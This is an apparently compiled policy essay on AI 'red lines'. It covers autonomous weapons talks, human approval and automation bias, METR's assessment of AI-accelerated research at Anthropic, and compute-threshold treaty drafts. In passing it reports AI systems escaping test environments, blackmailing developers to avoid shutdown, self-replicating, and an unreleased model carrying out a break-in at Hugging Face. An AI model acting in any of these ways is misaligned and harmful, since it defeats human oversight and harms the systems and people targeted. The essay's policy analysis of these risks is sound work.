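The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The draft under discussion in early 2026 called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to Al-Monitor (2026). This combined "judgment", the American term, with "control", the campaigners' term, and made how much of either a weapon needs depend on the context. Russia and the United States argued that existing law was sufficient.

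On 4 September the expert group adopted by consensus a definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems, which EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reproduces. The definition covers a combination of weapons and other components that is "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), required the components to be "functionally integrated" and would have counted a system as autonomous even if a person had set the parameters for its targets.

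The words "capable of" make this a capability line. A drone whose operator approves every shot falls under the definition if it could also work without approval. This helps inspectors, who could examine the drone without knowing what its operator did. But limiting how people use the drone still requires a separate rule about the act.

Aurel Sari, who wrote the analysis for EJIL: Talk!, also sees a problem with networked weapons. One sensor may find a possible target, a second may confirm it and a separate launcher may fire. These parts may swap roles from one attack to the next, so nobody can list in advance which machines make up the weapon. The older wording clearly excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. It is less clear which supporting equipment counts under the new wording.

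The experts' final report also weakened other provisions. Hankyoreh 21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) reports that it dropped wording on human control. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the report did not fully reflect progress in the talks, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. In October, 163 states backed a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

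However, the convention works by consensus, so one state can block what 163 want. Its review conference in Geneva ended early on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the wording through the final night. A majority had begun the week in favour of negotiating a legally binding protocol, which became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions were gone. Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the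 account of the outcome matches the Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Each concession was small, and the majority had no obvious point at which to stop conceding.

### A line at the target instead

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed rules that depend less on what the human does. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people. It would also restrict other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A tank remains a military object, but a bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry schoolchildren in the afternoon. A weapon programmed to attack the bus may therefore strike after it has stopped being a lawful target.

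Whether a weapon's target profile represents a person is a clearer line than "meaningful human control", because it depends on the weapon's design and an expert with the software could often check it. The line also follows an existing moral and legal concern that a machine may fail to recognise that a soldier is wounded or trying to surrender.

The ban would not be easy to verify, though, because a drone that recognises tanks needs only new software to recognise people, and that change isn't visible from outside. It would also fail to prevent many deaths, since tanks have crews. Even so, it would give a rival or a court a more definite question to answer after an attack than how much judgement somebody had exercised. The experts' draft of July 2026 did not contain the ban, and it had dropped the restriction to military objects found in earlier drafts.

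### Present but not deciding

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's advice even when they have good evidence against it. In a standard experiment, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flying task that included watching a set of gauges. Some students had a computer aid that announced problems and recommended responses. The researchers told them that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

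All the students with the aid had the information and authority to overrule it. When it failed to announce a problem, they missed 41 per cent of such events, while students without the aid missed 3 per cent of the same events. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it 65 per cent of the time.

The students' results may not apply to trained officers, and the artificial task may have exaggerated the effect. But Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and found the bias in experts as well as beginners. They also found that training and instructions did not prevent it. If officers behaved like the students, and software proposed 1,000 targets of which 100 were wrong, the officers would approve about 65 of the wrong ones. They would still prevent about 35 mistaken attacks.

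In a similar wartime case in March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq, killing both airmen aboard. The system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and the battery's crew fired. British investigators found that the crew had about a minute to decide and that Patriot crews were trained to trust the system.

### What an approval step is still worth

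A weak approval step can still help by adding time, even if the person approving has no special insight. The same British inquiry found that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the jet's flight path was changing.

Delay matters even more in nuclear warning. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system showed five American missiles approaching. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five. Petrov could not launch anything, so he would not have counted as the human in the loop under a narrow reading of the Lima sentence. That is a good reason to prefer the Seoul wording, which also covers the people who inform the decision.

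An approval step also makes a particular person answerable for the attack. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) welcomed the decision by delegates at the UN talks to keep the principle that responsibility cannot pass to machines. There is some evidence that responsibility changes behaviour. In a second experiment, published in 2000, Skitka and her colleagues found that people made fewer automation errors when they expected to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability for other parts of the task did not have the same benefit. An approval step will therefore probably help less in an army that praises officers for speed than in one that investigates their mistakes.

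However, the responsibility may fall on the wrong person. If an officer has 20 seconds to decide and a screen showing "enemy tank, 94 per cent", punishing the officer for a mistake may protect the people who chose the software and set the time limit. An approval rule would be fairer and do more good if it also made commanders responsible for how much time and information the officer gets.

### What logs and inspections could show

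An army could keep signed records of every approval, like the mandates for AI agents' purchases. Each record would contain the officer's signature, the time and a hash of what was on the screen. The ICRC's paper supports a requirement in the draft UN text that autonomous weapons be traceable and explainable. Signed records would help meet that requirement.

An investigator could learn from the log whether anyone approved an attack, how long they took and whether they opened the original video, but it would be harder to learn whether they had thought about the decision. An officer who rejects none of 1,000 proposals may have excellent software or may not be reading the proposals. To tell which, the investigator would need to know how many proposals were wrong, and armies are often unable or unwilling to find that out after a strike.

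A better check is to plant errors. Airport security agencies already project images of fake weapons onto scanner screens to see whether staff notice them. In an exercise, an inspector could add 20 false targets to the proposals an officer receives. An officer who really reviews the proposals might catch 18, while one who approves them automatically might catch 2, so even a short exercise would show the difference. The test measures the whole arrangement, including the pace and the screen, and nobody has to define "meaningful". An agreement would still have to set a pass mark, which would be as arbitrary as any other threshold, and people who know they are being tested are more alert than they would be in the middle of the night, weeks into a war.

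These methods suit a defence ministry, a parliament or a court that can demand the records. A rival state could not get those records without also learning what the other side's sensors can detect and whom that side planned to attack. The rival could attend a staged exercise, but the host would choose its best officers and slow down the stream. The most independent evidence may come from wreckage. An enemy who recovers a largely intact drone may be able to tell from its processor and software that it could pick its own target after losing its radio link, but may not be able to tell whether somebody had approved that target first.

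## Taking humans out of AI research

AI companies increasingly use their own models to do AI research, including the research that produces better models. If each new model does that research better than the last, it can speed up the development of the next, a process called recursive self-improvement. The British mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1966 as an "intelligence explosion", in which machines repeatedly design better machines. In a September 2026 essay quoted in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), Dario Amodei defined recursive self-improvement as "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI". He warned that it could outpace people's ability to understand and control these systems.

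Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, and 20 of them put automated AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. The concern that it would amplify every other risk came up in 18 interviews, and the concern that regulation and human understanding would fall behind came up in 17.

### From an act line to a rate line

A limit on self-improvement can start as a ban on a discrete act, under which no AI system may develop its successor without human direction. The Beijing statement's clause on successors comes close to this. Whether a developer has broken such a ban seems like a yes-or-no question, because a laboratory with human researchers clearly differs from one without any.

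But few people expect researchers to leave all at once. Seventeen of the interviewees described a gradual path in which AI tools first speed up researchers, then take over parts of a project, and finally run whole research cycles alone. A person gives directions throughout the first two stages and arguably in the third, since someone could tell a thousand agents to "make a better model" and do nothing more.

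Human direction also does little to limit the speed of AI research. Suppose a laboratory needs 100 days to produce a better model, and a person spends two of those days reviewing the results and deciding what to do next. If AI does the other 98 days' work ten times faster, the cycle takes 2 + 9.8 = 11.8 days. Progress is then about 8.5 times as fast, even though a person still directs every cycle.

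Anyone who fears the speed will therefore also want a limit on the rate of progress, such as a rule that AI may not more than double it. But a factor of 2 is no more natural a limit than 1.8 or 2.5, so the rule has the same weakness as the 150-kiloton threshold.

In May 2026 the independent evaluator METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report on Opus 4.6 and objected that its argument missed the possibility of a large speed-up before AI fully automated research. METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model was very low. Anthropic's current policy covers both full automation and a large speed-up, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The company also crosses it if AI helps to double the pace at which its models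 improve.

### Five steps in a research cycle

The table divides the work of making a new model into steps. Most of the public evidence concerns Anthropic, so other laboratories may differ.

| Step | AI's part by late 2026 | Could a person's absence be the line? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a question | People still led | Hard to check, because a person can pick from an AI's list |
| Write the code | AI wrote most of it | Too late |
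| Run the training | AI helped, but made no major contribution alone to the most important parts | Starting a large run is at least a distinct event |
| Judge the results | AI graded many tasks and read records in bulk | People can gradually read less and less |
| Approve the next model | People decided, as far as is publicly known | Clear and rare, but it hardly slows anything |

The entry on training is based on METR's findings from autumn 2026. METR understood that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of the process, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". In November, Anthropic judged that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not seem close to replacing its research staff. AI already played a large part in judging results in some areas, such as Anthropic's review of its own transcripts for misuse of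 internet access.

AI can write most of the code while speeding up research much less than it speeds up coding. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, points out that if the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck, output is capped however fast coding becomes. For example, if coding takes half of a project's time and becomes eight times faster, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/8 = 0.56 of the original time, a speed-up of 1.8. Even instant coding would only double the pace. Kwa stresses that this is a personal view and that others at METR disagree with the modelling.

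This arithmetic gives companies a reason to automate the remaining steps too. One professor told Field and colleagues that once humans become the bottleneck, companies will try to remove them "by all means". Fifteen interviewees distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Choosing research questions may therefore be the last step that people give up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a projection by Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 if the trend in the company's internal data continues.

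If the line is crossed when no human decides what the research is for, then the first step, choosing the question, matters most. But an inspector would struggle to tell whether a researcher chose the question or accepted an AI's suggestion. Approval of the finished model is easier to check because it leaves a signature, though it may be approval in name only, like an officer's approval of a long list of targets.

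A better place for the line may be the start of a large training run. A rule could require a named person to approve the run's purpose and design before it begins. Such runs are expensive, fairly rare, and occupy many chips for a long time, so an inspector could compare the approvals with computing records. The rule would need a scope clause to define "large". It would miss improvements that need no large run and do little to limit the speed of work between runs. But it would be easier to apply than a general rule about "human direction".

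### What AI researchers thought of red lines

Field and colleagues interviewed each participant for 40 to 60 minutes in August and September 2025. They found seven of the participants through published papers, eight through conference workshops and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. One researcher sorted the answers into themes, and Claude classified people's positions on the main questions, so the exact counts are somewhat uncertain. Recruiting through a network of AI safety researchers may also have raised the share of participants who were worried.

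The interviewers defined a red line as a limit that should trigger a big response from developers or governments. Participants were divided on such lines, and even supporters saw problems with them. The objection that a concrete line becomes "decoupled" from the risk is especially strong for automated research. A score on a test of research skill is concrete, but a laboratory might double its pace by running thousands of copies of a model that falls below that score. A ban on "autonomous self-improvement" is closer to what people fear, but they would disagree about what it covers. One participant noted that even a compiler, which turns a programmer's code into machine instructions, does some optimising of its own.

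A rule requiring human direction tracks the risk no better. In the 100-day example, the laboratory follows the rule and progress still speeds up more than eightfold. A crude bright line against releasing weights can still be useful, because release itself removes the developer's control. Removing a person from one research step has no comparable effect, so a crude line is less useful here.

Five participants clearly preferred mandatory reporting and monitoring to fixed limits, and often said so without being asked. One thought a threshold set early might turn out to be "not that big of a deal", in which case it would hold back useful work. Reporting works better under a government that can punish its own companies for lying than between rivals, who would want to check the reports.

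Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Evidence from the following year supports the company researchers on the early stages of automation, but doesn't yet show how far it can go. One professor from China had the impression in 2025 that people there thought an intelligence explosion was years away and that Chinese companies cared mainly about applications. If the Chinese government thought the same, it would have less reason to make concessions for a limit on self-improvement.

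### Measuring the pace at Anthropic

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the assessment for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

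The main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. METR estimated that this number had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

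Suppose a treaty set the limit at 2, and inspectors could measure the pace as precisely as METR's confidence interval suggests, with a standard deviation of about 0.16 on the log scale. A laboratory whose true pace was 1.7 would measure above the limit about 15 per cent of the time, and one at 2.3 about 81 per cent of the time. Early seismic monitoring was less accurate than this for tests near 150 kilotons. But the interval covers only random error. A choice such as whether to include other companies' models can shift every measurement in the same direction, as the rock under Kazakhstan did with seismic readings.

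The tasks are also a limitation, because most have clear answers that software or a language model can grade. AI may be improving more slowly on work that is harder to define.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, the pace without AI would have been about 1.18. AI therefore multiplied the pace by 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6. Anthropic would clearly have complied with a rule that AI itself may not double the pace (1.6), but would have been very close to the limit under a rule against doubling the pace with AI's help (1.9), so the drafters would have to specify which they meant.

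METR found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers cannot fully check this finding or the headline estimate, because Anthropic used its right to remove non-public information and took out most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its broad conclusions and to disclose that it had relied on withheld material. It acknowledged that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

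### A threshold met by expectation

Under Anthropic's definition, which Zinner quotes, the pace of progress has doubled when one year brings as much progress as two years at the baseline rate. The baseline takes into account the fastest sustained progress the company has seen without significant help from AI, and the progress it would now expect without such help. Nobody can measure the second, because it is hypothetical. The definition also requires that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

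In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2. The company was less certain in the private version of the report (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Its central estimate there was just below 2, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. By November, Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had read the later assessment, thought Anthropic had crossed it. These researchers were on good terms and had far more information than any foreign government would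 get, yet they could not settle whether the company had passed the threshold of 2.

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which required it to describe its risks to investors. Its first filing, on 26 October, warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 9 November it judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold. The next day it announced that Anthropic had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The two judgements are compatible because the first was about a single model and the second was about where the research is heading.

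It is sensible for a company to base its own precautions on what it expects, because test scores show a faster pace only after the research behind them is finished, and waiting for them means acting late. But outsiders can't easily check forecasts, and Anthropic withheld its forecasts for future models. Zinner notes that in the filing, Anthropic did not identify those models or say how much acceleration it expects. A government could hardly punish a rival for what the rival expects to happen, and a rule that did so would reward optimistic forecasts.

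Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop, and the company said it was evaluating the implications. Under its policy, Anthropic plans to keep closer records of important AI development work, use AI to monitor staff and AI systems for security threats, and test its models' alignment more. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to them alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the first filing as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals without it. On that reading, Anthropic has a great deal to gain from crossing a line here.

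### The calls of September 2026

On 7 September Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, asked the countries that host AI development to agree on international red lines. He said that AI that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off, "is AI that is too powerful" (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Five days later, in his essay, Amodei urged the industry to improve its models more slowly.

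On 28 September Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, responded to a joint statement on AI by several heads of state. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) cited Türk's call for countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until research has made it safe. Brakel endorsed the call and asked governments to invest in technology for verifying how computer chips are used, so that a later agreement could include both China and the United States. CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, three organisations that work on AI policy, also called for limits in September.

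"Limit the use" doesn't specify a step that people must keep doing or a pace that companies must not exceed. That is reasonable in an appeal meant to build pressure, but it gives a government nothing definite to check. Somebody would also have to decide when the research had made self-improvement safe, and the companies best placed to judge that would gain the most from deciding that it had.

A limit imposed late could still do some good, because crossing the line is partly reversible. A company can quickly take its agents off research work, but it would keep the models and methods they had already produced, and its staff might struggle to take over. Anthropic warned in its filing that it may lose sight of some processes to the point where people find them difficult to understand and control.

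### What a rival could see

A rival would learn little from the models a company releases. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump at the first Mythos model. That argument fails once the company's internal models are included. If companies keep their best research models internal, as many interviewees expected, public releases will become even less informative.

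Computing use is a more promising sign, because data centres are large and need a lot of power. But METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration, so a rival that tracked only training compute would probably have missed it. Running thousands of research agents also takes chips, but from outside, a chip running a research agent looks much like one serving a customer. In ten interviews, participants described a trade-off between using scarce chips for research and for serving customers. A company that suddenly turned customers away might be moving its chips to research, or it might have too many customers, as Moonshot did after it unveiled K3.

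A rival can also wait for disclosures and leaks. Anthropic's filings deserve some trust because American law punishes companies that mislead investors, but a secret government laboratory has no investors and makes no such filings.

Inspectors could learn far more. Amodei wants outside evaluators embedded in the leading laboratories, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has supported giving them access like that of employees. METR's work shows what this can achieve when a company is willing, and how much inspectors still depend on the company's own material. METR noted that Anthropic's February report relied heavily on non-public tests, monitoring and a staff survey. It found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. A company that wanted to deceive its inspectors could do much worse, for instance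 by showing them only its slower projects.

The evidence that best proves a line has been crossed may also be the most useful for a rival state to steal. Anthropic withheld material from publication because it might help competitors, and the American government would have a stronger reason to withhold it from China. Inspectors from a third country could see everything and publish only whether the pace was above or below the limit. Both governments would then have to trust the inspectors' judgement, which would be harder if the estimate were close to the limit, such as 1.97.

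The restraint condition, (p − q) × L ≥ g, shows how much access matters. Suppose a faster research pace is worth 60 to a state. If inspectors could measure as well as in the example above, p − q would be 0.81 − 0.15 = 0.66, and the rival's response would have to inflict a loss of about 91 to deter a crossing. If the rival had only public models and satellite pictures of data centres, p − q might be 0.05, and the loss would have to be 1,200.

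The chip technology that Brakel wants governments to fund could narrow this difference without revealing the research to a rival. It might show that a large training run took place on a given date, which would help enforce a rule that somebody must approve each run. But inspectors still couldn't tell from it whether that person had chosen the experiment or only signed for it.

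## What the cases share and where they differ

The table puts the four questions to the six AI acts.

| Act | Is there a clear gap? | Who can see a crossing? | Can anyone undo it? | Has it already happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a model's weights | Yes: either anyone can download the file or not | Everyone, at once | No: copies stay in circulation | Yes, for many models |
| Letting an agent use the internet unsupervised | Only at "no connection", since filters and approvals come in degrees | The developer if it is watching, and sometimes the victim first | The connection, yes; a break-in, no | Yes, by decision, by mistake and by escape |
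| Letting an agent spend without approval | Yes for a single payment, but caps and budgets blur it | Payment companies and their governments, but not a rival | The permission, yes; the money, sometimes | Yes, mostly in tiny cryptocurrency payments |
| Self-replication without permission | Fairly clear, once a rule defines a copy and whose permission counts | Many people in a large outbreak, though few could trace it | One copy, yes; a spreading outbreak, hardly | Only in experiments, on public evidence |
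| Taking people out of a nuclear launch or an attack | Nuclear: yes, at the final decision. Conventional: no, the person's part shrinks gradually | Hardly anyone outside the armed forces | The arrangement, yes; the strike, no | Nuclear: no public case. Conventional: yes, for decades |
| Taking people out of AI research | No: AI takes over one step after another | The company, and outsiders only with its help | Partly: the resulting models and methods remain | In part: AI writes most of the code, but people still lead |

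No act does well in every column, and some answers depend on the wording of the rule. The self-replication entry, for example, is based on a ban on copying to other people's machines without permission, not the Beijing statement's ban on the ability to self-replicate.

### A line can be clear but hidden, or visible but arbitrary

The cases differ in whether they are discrete and whether outsiders can see them. Publishing weights is both discrete and easy to see, so the two properties can be mistaken for one. Removing the officers from a launch centre is discrete, but a rival cannot see it. The pace of AI research is neither discrete nor visible from outside. Training compute is continuous but measurable.

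Nothing changes in a training run as it passes 10^24 operations. But an inspector can estimate how many operations a data centre has performed from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran, without knowing what the model can do. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs up to 990 trillion operations a second. A thousand of them running at half that speed would take about 23 days to reach 10^24.

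Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, build a draft treaty on this idea. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to halt work towards AI that outperforms people at every mental task. Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would set these limits:

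- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations.
- A run between 10^22 and 10^24 needs a report in advance, methods from an approved list, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Runs below 10^22 are free of oversight.
- Further training of an existing model may use at most 10^23 operations.

Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored building. Sixteen of these chips at full speed need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so an undeclared cluster of legal size would be too slow for a banned run.

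Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit training operations instead. They chose 10^24 operations because it is slightly below the 3 × 10^24 used for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, and below the level at which they expected danger. It also left some margin for better algorithms. Models trained with about 10^22 operations had so far looked harmless, and a hobbyist would not reach that level by accident. These reasons support only an approximate limit, and Scher and colleagues call their exact numbers guesses.

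A power of ten stands out a little as a threshold, but the powers of ten on either side of it stand out just as much. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) note in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* that the European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 to identify models that need closer attention, while an American executive order, since rescinded, used 10^26.

Better algorithms also weaken any such numerical limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a year of progress would cut the operations needed for a model like DeepSeek-V3 from 3 × 10^24 to the legal limit of 10^24. A model that needs 10^24 operations today would need 10^22 after about 4.2 years, since 3^4.2 is roughly 100, and a developer could then train it without telling anyone. Progress can also come in jumps. The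 transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement by a factor of 7.2 on its own, nearly two years' progress at the usual rate.

The parties could respond by lowering the limits. The draft lets the head of its technical body do so at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both accept it, so each reduction would reopen the negotiation. The parties would also have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, equivalent to about five H100s after one year and about two after two years, until the rule covered ordinary computers.

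The draft's other answer is to ban research that makes training more efficient. The measurable limit on compute therefore depends on a second limit that is much harder to check, because research is harder to see than a data centre. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. They find it somewhat reassuring that few people have the necessary skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands. This becomes less reassuring as AI agents take over research work, because inspectors cannot count agents as they can count specialists.

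Scher and colleagues also cite the 150-kiloton threshold as a precedent for numerical caps, which they think prevent disputes over vague wording. The precedent is awkward, given nine years of accusations about yields. But their inspectors would work inside the data centre rather than thousands of kilometres away, so the measurement should be far better. Schelling's two commanders needed the river as a focal point because they could not talk. Governments that can write down a number and measure it accurately can manage without one, as drivers do with a speed limit. The lack of a focal point would matter most when the number had to change, and a compute limit would have to change often.

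### What the rule covers

Publishing the weights of a spam filter matters to nobody, so a ban on publishing weights needs a scope clause. One might read:

> No party shall make the weights of a covered model available for public download, or allow anyone under its jurisdiction to do so. A covered model is one trained with more than 10^25 operations, counting those used to train any model from which it was made.

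Suppose a Chinese company publishes a model with 100 billion weights and reports training it on 15 trillion tokens. For a model that uses all its weights on every token, developers usually estimate training compute as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. That gives 9 × 10^24 operations, just inside the limit. American analysts suspect that the company used 18 trillion tokens, which gives 1.08 × 10^25, just outside it. Anyone who downloads the file can count the weights, but the file does not record the number of training tokens. The two governments therefore agree that the company published the model but cannot agree on whether it broke the rule.

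They might also disagree about the last few words of the clause. If the company trained its model partly on the outputs of a larger American one, Washington could argue that the new model was "made from" the larger one and that both training runs count. Beijing could reply that the company received no weights. Adding "or on whose outputs it was trained" would settle that point but also cover a great many small models, since developers widely use such data.

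Defining covered models by ability would avoid counting operations, but it would bring back the problems with test scores. A hacking test would probably have cleared Kimi K3.

Defenders of act lines can reply that a dispute over scope is narrower than a dispute over the whole limit, which is partly right. There is no dispute about publication if a model stays private, however close it is to the compute threshold. If both sides can estimate compute to within a factor of two, they can disagree only about models between 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25. If published models were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10^21 to 10^27, about one in ten would fall in that band.

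But companies that want to publish the best model they legally can would aim just below the limit. The disputed band would then fill up with the most capable open models, which are the ones a rival worries about. Drafters could reduce this problem by setting the limit low, where the models near it are too weak to be worth disputing. However, that would ban many harmless models, and better algorithms would gradually make the models below the limit stronger.

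Some rules against specific acts can define their scope by a fact instead of a level. A rule on internet access could cover only models running without their safeguards, and a rule on payments could cover only systems in which a language model makes the decision. The rule on nuclear launch needs almost no further definition, because governments already know what a nuclear weapon is. Exemptions can make scope harder to define. The draft by Scher and colleagues would allow larger training runs for medical technology and self-driving vehicles, so somebody would have to decide whether a general model that reads X-rays counts as medical.

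### Small steps

Nearly every act in the table can be done in smaller steps. A developer can give the weights to one more partner, unblock one more website or raise a spending cap by a tenth. An army can add one more target to a list that an officer approves as a whole.

Dividing an act into small steps weakens deterrence under the restraint condition, (p − q) × L ≥ g. Take the earlier example in which restraint held, with g = 10, p − q = 0.85 and L = 50, and divide the act into ten steps that each bring a gain of 1. If every step still drew the full response, p would have to exceed q by only 0.02. But few governments would impose a loss of 50 over a tenth of a breach. If each step draws only a protest that imposes a loss of 1, the expected extra loss per step is 0.85, which is less than the gain, so the state benefits from taking each step. After ten steps it has gained 10 at an expected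 extra loss of 8.5.

A rule of "none" resists gradual erosion, because a government that ignores the first step has visibly given up the rule. But such a rule is possible only while the act has not yet happened. As far as the public knows, no one has launched nuclear weapons without a human decision, and no AI system has copied its own weights onto strangers' machines. Companies already sell AI agents that use the internet and spend money, so it is too late for a rule of "none" on either. For published weights, the rule can cover only models more capable than the best open ones, and that threshold rises with every major release.

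When an act has several steps, drafters have to choose the step at which to draw the line. Choosing an early step leaves more room for error, but early steps are usually harder to see. For example, a private copy of the weights is harder to see than a public download.

### Lines that come too late

An act line can also leave the danger in place even when nobody crosses it, because the dangerous system exists before anyone does the prohibited act. A laboratory that is banned from publishing weights can still use the model itself or give it to an army, and a ban on self-replication leaves the ability in place for anyone who chooses to break the ban.

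Scher and colleagues argue for stopping before developers train a dangerous model. Once such a model exists, governments would have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones, which would take more intrusive inspections. A model that could do AI research might also find more efficient methods, which would weaken the limit on compute.

The draft by Scher and colleagues shows how hard it is to act early. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations, and many of the weights were public. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using those public models. They would cap further training at 10^23 operations to prevent large improvements to them, which is a reasonable aim given what Moonshot achieved by training K3 further.

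A line drawn after a system is built can still limit who has it and what they do with it. Suppose one person in a million would use a model to attempt a mass killing. If 2,000 employees can use it, the chance that at least one of them is such a person is 0.2 per cent, and most employees could not act unnoticed. If a million people download it, the chance is 63 per cent. Similarly, the nuclear powers had built thousands of weapons before the 1996 test ban, but the ban still made new designs harder to develop.

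The reply works well against misuse by strangers. It does little about a government that misuses its own model, or about a model that causes harm before its release, as when an unreleased OpenAI model carried out most of the break-in at Hugging Face.

One advantage of setting a limit after training is that people can test the finished model first. A limit set before training has to rely on a forecast, and if the forecast overstates the danger, the limit blocks useful work.

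### What experts and governments have preferred

Experts and governments have mostly preferred to set limits by level, such as a model's capability or training compute, rather than by discrete act. In September and October 2024, Schuett and colleagues, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and Oxford University, invited 379 experts to rate 98 statements about thresholds for advanced AI from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and 166 took part. Average agreement was 1.13 for capability thresholds, 1.01 for red lines and 0.28 for training compute thresholds. The experts disagreed with each other most about the statement on compute thresholds. They agreed (1.20) that compute should not be the only test of unacceptable risk, because it is a poor guide to danger.

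The survey defined a red line as a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards, so it did not measure support for red lines based on acts. The most popular statement was that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56), but the experts also agreed that weaknesses in existing tests make capability thresholds hard to set and check (1.21). A limit on publication would need a separate threshold for open models, which people from companies leaned against (−0.42) and everyone else leaned in favour of (0.52).

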